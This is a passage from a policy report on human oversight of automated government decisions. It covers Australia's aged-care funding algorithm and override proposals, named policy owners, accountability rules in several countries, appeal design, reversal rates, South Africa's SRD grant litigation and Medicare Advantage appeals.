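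But a locked formula gives consistent results only if assessors enter consistent answers. According to the same commentary, the tool combines 11 assessment instruments, each with some error. If one assessor records that a woman can bathe alone and another records that she needs help, the formula may put her on different levels. An assessor who can't change the result also has a reason to change an answer to get the level they think is right, which would make the data less reliable and hide the assessor's disagreement with the formula.

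The department could allow overrides and still keep much of the consistency. It might require a written reason and a second clinician's agreement for each override, then check whether some assessors raised levels much more often than others. This would be slower than accepting the formula's answer, but only when a clinician disagreed with it.

#### What nobody has measured

The Ombudsman's findings concern the law, the department's oversight and the lack of explanation. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, though Orange City Life says that many were inappropriate.

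In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to revise the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before launch. These accounts are compatible if the department tested the questions and used past assessments to adjust the formula, but never tried the final version on people before making it binding.

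The commentary describes a better test, in which researchers would assess a large number of people, see what care each one actually needed, and check whether the services they received led to good results. The designers instead asked experts to estimate how much support a person would need, based on that person's answers. Experts can disagree about such estimates, and the commentary reports no public evidence that anyone had compared them with what happened to people afterwards.

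Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they decided. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. The 59% is only a rough guide to the tool's error rate, since people who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad result. Reversals can also understate error, as a later section explains. The reviews do show that results the assessors could not change were not always right.

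#### Proposals to restore the override

In an interim report published in November 2026, a Senate committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the Support at Home algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* adds that the committee made 19 recommendations and wanted the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Government senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

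The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has also introduced a bill whose title refers to "Restoring Human Override". The Senate has not yet passed it.

The government has instead promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The January route could help people with unusual conditions that the formula handles badly. It may do little for someone whose result is one level too low, because an error like that is hardly exceptional, even though it is serious.

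An assessor who can correct a result during the assessment can also do so before it reaches the person, whereas under a review route the person receives the wrong result first and then waits, perhaps with too little care, while someone else reconsiders it. The department could reduce this harm by paying for the level of care the assessor recommends until the review is over, though it would have to decide whether to recover the difference from people whose reviews fail.

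### What four failures can show about cause

These four cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often an agency without a working gate harms people. Suppose 100 agencies have a working gate and 100 don't, and ten in each group fail badly. An investigator who studied only the ten failures without one would find the same defect every time and might blame it for all of them. She would need to know about the other 190 agencies to see that the gate had made no difference.

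Some automated systems without a human gate may work well for years and never attract an inquiry. Norway's software for some immigration applications, for instance, may cause few complaints because it can only approve them. Gates can also fail without attracting attention. Polish advisers could override their profiling software, but some of their managers discouraged them from doing so.

Each system had several faults at once, so it is hard to say how much the missing gate contributed. Robodebt had no proper human check, but it also used a bad formula based on averages and put the burden of proof on recipients. Centrelink's staff had sometimes used averages to calculate debts before the software took over. If an official had had to approve every debt but been told to accept averages, he would have approved most of the same debts, more slowly. He would have prevented them only if he could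 insist on payslips and had time to read them.

The strongest evidence about cause comes from following a single decision through the system. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, the law required an official to consider whether to cancel a payment, but records show that the software cancelled payments before any official had considered it. This explains why the cancellations were unlawful without any comparison with other agencies, but it doesn't show how many people would have kept their payments if officials had considered their cases. DEWR could estimate that number by giving a sample of the 985 files to officials who had not seen them before and asking them to decide whether to cancel.

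The health department could test its aged-care tool without a new law. It could ask assessors to record the funding level they would choose before they see the algorithm's, and have independent clinicians decide a sample of the cases where the two differ. It could also send two assessors to some of the same people to measure how much their decisions vary. If the assessors differed widely from each other and the clinicians usually chose the algorithm's level, the department would have evidence for its argument about consistency.

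A missing gate also can't explain why the agencies continued after someone pointed out the fault. Robodebt ran for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, and DEWR took almost ten months to pause its cancellations after the lawyers' warning. Once the fault had been pointed out, both agencies had the information they needed to investigate, but neither had made anyone responsible for stopping the software during an investigation.

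## Named policy owners

Once the benefits agency knows that four-weekly pay is causing false flags, someone has to stop the rule. The official who approved the cleaner's deduction can reject her next flag, but the software will keep flagging everyone else with two paydays in a month. A *policy owner* is the named person or office accountable for a rule, its threshold and its suspension. Organisations often call someone the owner when that person does a different job.

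### Four roles in one deduction

| Role | Who it is in the cleaner's case | What this person can put right |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The programmer who made the software compare monthly totals | Faults in the code |
| Operator | The official who approved the deduction | One file, before the payment run |
| Policy owner | The manager who chose the threshold of a fifth | The rule, for everyone it affects |
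| Appeal reviewer | The second official, who read the payslips | One file, after the woman has lost money |

The programmer built the comparison the agency asked for, so he can fairly say that his code works. But the agency asked for the wrong comparison, and neither he nor the two officials were responsible for noticing that. If the agency's records list him as the "model owner", a manager reading them may assume that someone has that responsibility.

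A small organisation may have to give one person two of these jobs. An owner who also decides a few files each month will probably learn from them, but one who hears appeals has to judge her own rule and may find it hard to tell a recipient that it was wrong. The roles can also merge by accident. If a supplier delivers the software with a threshold of a fifth and nobody at the agency changes it, the supplier has in effect chosen the rule without any duty to explain it to the cleaner.

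### What an owner has to be able to do

The owner should approve the rule before it can affect anyone. She needs to see the wording, the threshold, the law it applies and the results of any test, and she has to be free to refuse. If any of these changes, the rule should go back to her for approval, even if the change is in the law and the software stays the same.

The policy owner must also be able to see the trigger records, both singly and in bulk. One refusal for "two paydays in March" looks like an oddity, but several hundred show that the rule is wrong. If the supplier holds the records and charges for each report, she may never see enough of them to notice the problem.

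A rule with an expiry date stops unless its owner renews it. This is stronger than a review date, because a rule with a review date stays in force if everyone forgets the review. The agency should use expiry dates mainly for rules that take something away. If a rule that grants housing support expired over a holiday, thousands of people could miss their rent.

The policy owner must be able to suspend the rule without first proving that it is wrong. With the official who stops 60% of wrong flags, one round of flags leads to 1,520 right deductions and 1,960 wrong ones. Using the policy gate's values, pausing for one round would prevent £5.88 million of harm and give up £1.52 million of benefit, or less if the agency makes the right deductions later. The agency could give her five working days after a credible warning to pause the rule or write down why she hasn't. Without a deadline, she can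 wait indefinitely for more advice while recipients lose money to wrong deductions.

The policy owner should answer for the rule by publishing what it does, how often it is wrong and when she has suspended it. But publishing a junior manager's name could expose her to abuse from people who have lost money. A job title and a monitored contact address would serve recipients nearly as well, provided the agency's own register links the title to a person.

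### Two agencies and no owner

Two agencies each did part of a policy owner's work for Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework. DEWR was responsible for the policy, and Services Australia's officials could see that the software gave them no way to spare someone's payment. Finding the fault required knowledge of both the law and the software, but Services Australia relied on DEWR's reading of the 2022 change.

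Two checkers can be worse than one if each relies on the other. Suppose an agency has a 60% chance of finding a fault when it knows it alone is responsible, but only a 30% chance when it believes another agency is also looking. If two agencies both check and work independently, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, which is lower than the 60% chance with a single responsible agency.

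The government could have named one owner in DEWR and given that person access to Services Australia's records. It could also have let either agency suspend the cancellations while requiring both to agree before they restarted. Either agency might then have stopped a lawful rule for a poor reason, but the harm would have been some delayed penalties. DEWR had the power to pause the cancellations and eventually used it, but nobody there had a duty to decide by a particular date.

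### Whom government rules name

Governments now require agencies to name people, though not always for the same job. Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Australia's are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, which supports the agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The UK has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing details of government tools. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on US federal agencies' use of AI.

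| | Whom the rules name | What that person must do | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or another person the department's head names | Publish an impact assessment, test and monitor the system, explain its decisions and tell people how to challenge them | Not explicit in the 2023 text |
| Australia | An accountable official for each agency and an owner for each AI use case | The owner assesses the use case, monitors it and repeats the assessment when necessary | Not mentioned in the accountability standard |
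| UK | A senior responsible owner, by job title | The standard asks for the title but sets no duties for its holder | None |
| US | A chief AI officer for each agency | Oversee compliance and decide whether to waive a safeguard | Agencies must stop high-impact uses that lack the required safeguards, unless they have a waiver |

Canada comes closest to naming the owner of the rule, because an assistant deputy minister is in charge of both the programme and the software. The assistant deputy minister's duties still apply when a system is described as advisory. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation.

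The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments must now also approve their impact assessments, not just review and update them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have gone further by requiring the responsible official to document complaints and human overrides and use them to correct faults. This is close to the owner's need to see trigger records.

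Under the draft, the official would also approve a summary of how the system was fair and effective and send it to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* shows that reviewers had recommended a firmer measure, a signed report confirming that the department complied. The current assessment guidance refers to a reporting clause with the same number as the draft's, so the government probably adopted some version of the summary.

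A questionnaire determines how senior the approver must be. Under the 2023 text, systems at the two lower impact levels need no special approval to operate and may make decisions without direct human involvement. At level III the department's head must approve the system, at level IV the Treasury Board must, and at both levels a person must make the final decision. A system that scores 88 of the 169 available risk points is at 52%, which is level III. But if the department's answers about consultation and safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, it can take 15% off the risk score, which brings the system down to 44%, or level II. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one, so not knowing about a risk can lower the score.

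Canada's rules probably would not have caught the Australian fault. They require a review of the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes, but in Australia the law changed and the software stayed the same. The scope guide also excludes software that applies a rule from legislation without replacing anyone's judgement. The automatic cancellations might have qualified for this exclusion while the law used the word "must", then lost it when Parliament changed the word to "may". In that case, an assistant deputy minister would have had to notice that a system outside the directive had come under it. She would have been more likely to catch the fault if the directive had already covered the system, because she would have had to check the system's outcomes regularly against the programme's legislation.

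Canadian departments may also have several senior people who could claim responsibility for the same system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide sur les responsabilités ministérielles en matière d’IA* (2026) recommends that chief data officers take a leading role in adopting and governing AI, and leaves chief information officers responsible for the strategic management of technology and data. Neither role replaces the assistant deputy minister's duties under the directive, so a recipient who asks the department who is in charge could easily get three different answers.

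Australia's requirement is newer. The policy took effect on 15 December 2025, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies twelve months from that date to designate an owner for each AI use case the policy covers. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) scheduled the first new requirement for June 2026 and the rest for December. Agencies must record each owner's name and email address in an internal register and send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. For high-risk uses, the register must also give the date of the next review. These details are useful to an auditor, but the standard does not require agencies to give a recipient the owner's name.

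The standard allows agencies to split an owner's accountability between business and technology staff and to delegate the work. Splitting can make sense because one person may not understand both the model and the law. The Digital Transformation Agency similarly assigns an owner to each of its own computer systems and an executive sponsor to each AI use, and the two are "together responsible" for using AI safely.

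As the Digital Transformation Agency describes this arrangement, the two also share the monitoring. The agency needs to decide beforehand whose view prevails if they disagree about whether to suspend a system.

The policy may also miss the systems that caused Australia's recent problems. The register lists four types of technology: generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. The software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework applied business rules, and the health department insists that its aged-care tool is not AI. An agency could therefore name an owner for a chatbot but not for a formula that determines someone's home care. Canada's directive avoids part of this problem by covering rules-based systems that assist or replace judgement.

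In June 2026, Australia also set up a committee to examine proposed AI uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, before agencies deploy them. Its advice is non-binding, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026), so the agency still decides whether to go ahead.

The British standard is more useful to people outside government, who can look up a tool and find the job title of its senior responsible owner. But that person may be in charge of the project that delivered the tool, and the entry doesn't show whether they can change its threshold. The American memorandum has stronger rules for stopping a tool. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even when a person oversees the decision. However, a chief AI officer oversees a whole agency's compliance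 and is unlikely to know why a benefits rule sets its threshold at a fifth rather than a quarter.

### Older rules in finance

Banks had to assign responsibility for models well before governments did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. It made a model's owner accountable for its use and performance. Staff independent of the owner and developers had to test the model and challenge its assumptions. Under the guidance, control staff should also have the authority to restrict a model's use.

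The benefits agency could likewise let a colleague in legal or audit pause the rule, in addition to its policy owner. The owner may have a savings target, and suspending her own rule means missing the target and admitting a mistake, so the colleague would have less to lose.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes people responsible rather than models. Each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can act against the manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but in October 2015 the government announced that it would leave the burden of proof with the regulators.

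Official evaluations found encouraging but weak evidence that the regime improved behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, nearly all the firms that answered the survey reported a positive effect. However, firms had an incentive to tell their regulator this, and other reforms after the financial crisis were also changing their behaviour. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority found that senior managers understood their accountability, but that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Neither evaluation measured how much customer harm the regime had prevented.

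### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, describes how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a system they barely control. She calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here the protection goes to the technology and the organisation behind it.

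One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut and made decisions that worsened the accident. The operators made mistakes, but the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

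The official in the benefits agency is in a similar position. He approved a wrong deduction, and the trigger record contains his name, but it may not show that managers gave him three minutes for a ten-minute check and put the payslips in another system. A record made for accountability can make it easier to blame him unless it also includes what he could see and how long he had.

Naming a policy owner helps if she controls the conditions that produced the error. If she can change the rule, put the payslips on the official's screen or reduce his caseload, it is reasonable to ask her why she didn't. But if the agency names a middle manager who can't see the records and needs a director's permission to suspend anything, the director can blame that manager when the next wrong deductions reach the newspapers, even though the manager, like the official, had little power to prevent them.

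An owner with real power can also shift blame back to officials. She might tell them to check every payslip without giving them more time. They will break this rule daily, and whenever a deduction goes wrong, she can show that somebody disobeyed. To prevent this, the agency should hold her responsible for the officials' workload and tools as well as for the threshold.

The reasonable-steps test in the Senior Managers Regime gives some protection to named managers who lacked control, because regulators must consider what they could have done. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He had been responsible for managing the supplier that did much of the work. Regulators had already fined the bank itself. A benefits agency could likewise investigate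 what a policy's owner knew and could have changed before disciplining her, and compensate recipients whatever it concludes.

### Whether a named owner reduces harm

No study appears to have measured how naming an owner, by itself, affects harm. In the Australian cases, agencies continued after warnings, and an owner with a deadline could plausibly have stopped them sooner. But DEWR had senior officials whose names everyone knew, and they waited for legal advice. An owner who also believed the cancellations were lawful might have waited just as long.

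Comparing organisations with and without named policy owners would not establish whether owners reduce errors, because an agency that names owners early may also have better lawyers, newer software and more careful managers. Agencies also usually introduce owners together with impact assessments, registers and training, so even a clear fall in errors would not show which of these measures caused it.

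A large government could run a fairer test on 60 rules. It would leave 20 unchanged, give 20 a named owner with no new powers, and give 20 an owner who could see the records and suspend the rule. Researchers would plant the same kinds of fault in copies of the software that could not affect anyone's payments, and measure how long each rule ran before someone stopped it. If only the third group did better, the powers would matter more than the name. If the second group improved just as much, publishing a name might be an inexpensive way to get faulty rules stopped sooner. The government would have to ensure that no manager owned rules in more than one group. Planted faults might also get a faster response than real ones, because stopping a copy does not interrupt anyone's payments.

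## What an appeal path must contain

A policy owner can stop a bad rule, but the cleaner still needs a way to get her £60 back. The owner may also learn from her appeal that the rule is bad, because she has the payslips that prove it.

Discussions of what an appeal should offer usually start from two American law articles. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that automated systems weaken the notice and the chance to be heard that a US agency owes people before it takes something from them. Letters don't explain the decision, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Programmers can also change a rule when they turn it into code, without the public consultation that a rule change would normally need.

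Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that people need a right to challenge decisions about themselves even when the systems are regulated in advance. They point out that such a right can set exact steps or only a general standard, and that it can guarantee a procedure with or without substantive rights. If a law gives people only a general right to contest a decision, the agency has to work out the steps itself.

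### The parts of an appeal

The cleaner needs notice before the agency deducts any money. She found out from her bank balance, too late to protect her rent. A letter should tell her that the agency plans to take £60 from each of her next four payments, that software proposed this, and how she can object. It also has to reach her. Michigan's unemployment agency sent questions to online accounts that many claimants had stopped checking.

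The letter must give the claimant reasons she can use. "You declared £480 for March, and your employer reported £480 on 2 March and £480 on 30 March" shows her both paydays, so she can see the mistake, which she couldn't do from "Our records indicate an overpayment". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that people can't meaningfully contest government action if they can't understand it or tell who is responsible for it. The letter should therefore also give the policy owner's job title and contact address, so that she can send a complaint about the rule to someone who can change it.

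The deadline should run from the day the person affected could reasonably have known about the deduction. Suppose the agency approves it on 10 April and allows 30 days from that date for an appeal. If no letter arrives and she notices the missing money on 1 May, she has only nine days left to find her payslips and write. The agency should also accept late appeals when there is a good reason, and correct any error it discovers itself, however much time has passed.

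Enforcement should normally wait until someone has decided the appeal. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, since a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, after weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government.

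Some people will appeal only to gain time, but a person who owes an agency £240 still owes it two months later. The argument for acting before the appeal is decided is stronger when the money could disappear, as when a bank freezes a payment to a suspected thief. The bank must then give the customer a decision within hours.

A pause doesn't help someone whose first application was refused, because she has no payment to protect. To help her, the agency would have to pay her something while she waits, and it might not get the money back if she loses.

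The reviewer must be able to consider new evidence and change the result, because an official who runs the same comparison on the same two totals will get £240 again. The reviewer should read the payslips before seeing the software's figure, and should not be the person who approved the deduction.

If she wins, the agency should repay the £60 and cover the late-rent charge the deduction caused. Someone also has to check that the money arrives.

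Finally, the agency should correct the rule for everyone it affected. Citron thinks the balancing test in *Mathews* handles this badly, because tracing how a system reached its result has a high fixed cost, while the benefit is spread over many cases. A specialist might charge the benefits agency £50,000 to trace how its software treats paydays. Nobody would spend that to correct one £240 deduction, but the same fault would take £480,000 from 2,000 people.

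### Appeal and recourse

An organisation can respond to an unhappy applicant by reconsidering its decision or by explaining what she should change to get a different result next time. The second response is called *recourse*. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as concerning a future decision and contesting as concerning a past one. An organisation that offers recourse assumes its decision was sound. A person who contests the decision believes something went wrong, and the organisation may have reasons not to help her find out what.

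Recourse usually relies on a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the output would have changed if some of the input had been different. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. These explanations are easy to produce and understand, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

A true counterfactual would be bad advice for the cleaner. The software flags a file if the reported pay is more than a fifth above the declared pay, so the agency could tell her that it would not have flagged her if she had declared at least £800. If she follows this the next time she has two paydays in a month, she won't be flagged and will have nothing to appeal against. But her housing support will fall by £160, because she will have declared £320 that the agency's rules don't count for that month. The agency might record the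 missing flag as an improvement.

To contest the deduction, the cleaner needs to know which figures the software compared and where they came from. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the first. By that standard, "I was paid twice in March" should be enough to open her appeal, and she could send the payslips later.

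Huang and Grote illustrate a data error with Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant. A bank's automated system refuses her because her recorded debts are too high for her income, but the record is wrong. If the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio it would have accepted, she would notice the mistake, since she could work out that her actual ratio was already lower. An explanation about some other factor would not reveal it. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants the data it holds and ask whether it is correct.

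Counterfactuals are more useful for showing discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could justify a review by itself. But many changes can reverse the same decision, and an employer could disclose only the harmless ones. Some problems also appear only in combination, as when changing an applicant's race or sex alone would make no difference but changing both would have led to an interview. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

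Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Without the limit, someone could collect enough answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. They accept that case workers cost money but don't say how much is reasonable to spend.

They also assume that software decides alone. The cleaner's case also involves an official, so she would need to know what he did with the software's recommendation. If the evidence field in the trigger record is empty, she can argue that he never opened her payslips.

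Recourse is still useful when the decision was right. Someone who forgot to declare a second job would benefit from clear instructions on reporting it. The agency can send those instructions in a separate letter, after the person has had a chance to dispute the debt.

### What the reversal rate leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency enforces all 6,500 of its flags, and 4,900 of the deductions are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly charged appeal, and 2% of the 1,600 people who do owe money, the agency receives 245 appeals from the first group and 32 from the second. If reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong deductions they see and none of the correct ones, 196 of the 277 appeals succeed.

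Reviewers have changed 71% of appealed decisions, a share called the *reversal rate*. But they have corrected only 4% of the agency's errors, because 95% of the people it wrongly charged never appealed.

The next table changes one thing at a time. In every row, the agency also makes 1,600 correct deductions, which 2% of the people affected appeal.

| | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Errors corrected |
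|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 wrong deductions, 5% appealed | 277 | 196 | 71% | 4% |
| 4,900 wrong deductions, 20% appealed | 1,012 | 784 | 77% | 16% |
| 400 wrong deductions, 5% appealed | 52 | 16 | 31% | 4% |
| 4,900 wrong deductions, 5% appealed, and reviewers repeat the software's check, reversing only 2% of the wrong ones | 277 | 5 | 2% | 0.1% |

When four times as many wrongly charged people appeal, appeals correct four times as many errors, but the reversal rate barely changes. When the software improves, the reversal rate falls by more than half, but a wrongly charged person is no more likely to get their money back. The reversal rate looks best in the last row, even though the appeals there work worst.

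In the first row, the agency reversed 196 of its 6,500 deductions. It could also truthfully announce that 97% of its deductions stood, even though three-quarters of all 6,500 were wrong.

To find out how many errors the appeals missed, the agency has to look at cases in which nobody appealed. If it rechecked a random 300 of the other 6,223 deductions, it would find that about 224 were wrong. (The next section looks at reversal rates from insurers, online platforms and gig work.)

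Correcting the rule fixes more errors than attracting extra appeals. Suppose two paydays in one month caused 2,000 of the 4,900 wrong deductions, and 100 of those 2,000 people appealed and 80 won. Once the policy owner sees the same reason 80 times, she can search the trigger records for everyone else with two paydays and repay them without waiting for them to appeal. That adds 1,920 corrections and raises the share of errors corrected from 4% to 43%.

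Caputo argues that US agencies have built up so many procedural duties that people find government neither effective nor legitimate. In his example, an agency took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air pollution standard. An appeal over £240 should be much simpler. If each of the 277 appeals cost £300, the total would be about £83,000. At £3,000 of harm per wrong deduction, the figure used for the policy gate, the 196 successful appeals concern £588,000 of harm, and a pause would prevent much of it.

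### Whether people know that software decided

People can't challenge the use of software if they don't know about it. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to use automated decisions. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, 17% (four agencies) disclosed in their official publication pages that they used them. Another 39% (nine) mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and 43% (ten) did not mention them. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

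All 23 agencies had met the basic duty to publish information about their work, so an agency could comply with that duty and still leave people uninformed. The review doesn't prove that 19 agencies were hiding something, because some may have legal permission to automate decisions but not use it, and some may explain automation in their letters, which the commissioner did not check. But a person reading an agency's website could not tell whether the agency didn't automate decisions or had failed to mention that it did.

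The commissioner recommended that agencies list the decisions for which they use automation and publish the principles behind that use. According to Mondaq, a new duty in Australia's privacy law will require covered organisations, from 10 December 2026, to say in their privacy policies if software makes, or plays a large part in making, important decisions about people.

This would help a journalist or a welfare lawyer more than it would help the cleaner. She is unlikely to read a privacy policy before her rent is due, and it would tell her only that the agency uses software on some files. She needs a sentence in the letter about her own deduction.

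### South Africa's relief grant

Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant could appeal, but they could not use the appeal to show what the software had missed. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It now pays R370 a month, less than half the 2023 food poverty line of R760. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the social security agency checked their means against government databases and bank records.

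The bank check added up the money paid into the account, regardless of what it was for. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to pay a niece's school fees. The income limit is R624, so the agency refuses her. She appeals, but the rules forbid new evidence, so she can't send her sister's message or the school's receipt. The agency reviews the same information and refuses her again. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley told the news site allAfrica that the appeal was also online-only.

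Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025, the judge declared both the bank check and the database check invalid (Twala, 2025). He found that the government's databases were out of date and that the agency refused people because their names appeared in them, without finding out why they were listed. He also held that people must be able to apply at the agency's offices.

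Twala widened the appeal by deleting the "not" from a regulation that said applicants "may not" rely on new information. The government had already conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing. Twala did not think a better appeal would be enough, because people with no money would still suffer from the delay between applying and appealing.

He made no order about the online appeal. A woman without a phone could so apply at an office with an official's help, but if the agency refused her, she would still have to get online to appeal.

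The government argued that a grant on this scale attracts fraud, that no other method could check incomes as reliably as bank records, and that the appeal existed to catch people the checks wrongly excluded. It also estimated that a narrower definition of income could raise the cost to R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that the government could not use them to save money by excluding eligible people.

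It is hard to tell how many people the online rule excluded. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. But the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that April, which would have reduced both numbers anyway. The campaign groups estimate that the online system shuts out about 14% of eligible people because they lack internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

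*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups also claim the database checks wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and the agency rejects 99% of appeals. Both figures come from one side in a lawsuit. Because the appeal excludes new evidence, it is hard to believe that the rejection rate is so high because the system is nearly always right and attracts many hopeless appeals. If 330 of every 1,000 people who appealed had been wrongly refused, and only ten won, the appeals would have corrected at most about 3% of those errors. The real share could be higher or lower, because the people who appeal may not resemble everyone the agency refuses.

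Both sides accepted that 10% to 15% of the applicants the agency approved received no payment in a given month. The agency blamed teething problems and wrong bank details, but Twala noted that teething problems should not last for years and ordered a plan to fix them. Someone who won an appeal could also go unpaid if nobody checked that the payment had gone through.

None of this is final, because Twala gave the government leave to appeal his ruling, as GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved its judgment. According to allAfrica's *South Africa*, the social development department says it can't finalise its policy on a longer-term income grant until the court rules. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, and the government has extended it until March 2028. The Institute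 for Economic Justice complains that the government chose to appeal instead of carrying out the ruling, so applicants don't know whether anyone will fix the faults.

### Rights to contest in law

The oldest general right considered here is the EU's right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since 2018. It covers decisions that software alone makes under a contract or with the person's consent. The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer must consider.

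The UK's newer version covers significant automated decisions more generally. In both places, the right applies only to solely automated decisions. If the official at the benefits agency took a meaningful part in the decision, the cleaner has to use the ordinary benefits appeal, which may be better or worse.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026, require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. In many cases, a business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A borrower may prefer the opt-out, since she can use it before anything goes wrong. The regulations don't cover government agencies, so they wouldn't help anyone in the cleaner's position.

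Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, comes closer to the list of parts above. It requires an organisation to give reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, so anyone planning to rely on the act should check the current text first.

As written, none of these rights to contest automatically stops enforcement while the person waits, and none requires the organisation to look for other people affected by the same mistake. A separate GDPR right lets someone who disputes the accuracy of her data ask the organisation to restrict its use while it checks, with some exceptions, and this can work as a partial pause. The cleaner would have trouble using this right against her employer's report, because the £960 is accurate and the agency's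 mistake was to conclude that half of it was undeclared income.

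## What appeals correct in health insurance, online platforms and gig work

If the benefits agency reverses the cleaner's deduction, it can pay back the £60. An insurer that wrongly refuses nursing care can't give a patient back the weeks she spent at home without it. How much an appeal corrects depends on how long it takes and what happens to the person meanwhile, as well as on who wins. The main rules in three sectors are:

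| | US Medicare Advantage | EU Digital Services Act | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can appeal | The patient, or her doctor for her | The person who posted the content, or someone who reported it | The driver or courier |
| Time limit for an answer | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise usually 30 days for care not yet received | None fixed for the platform, normally 90 days for an outside body | Two weeks |
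| What happens meanwhile | She goes without the care or pays for it | The post usually stays down | The account usually stays suspended |
| Whether a successful appeal must change the rule | No | No | Yes, the platform must take steps to avoid similar decisions |

### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. For many treatments, the insurer requires *prior authorisation*, meaning it must agree to pay before the patient receives the care. Insurers decided 52.8 million such requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7%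 of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

That works out at about 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded. Appeals changed about 9% of refusals, and another 3.6 million stood because nobody appealed.

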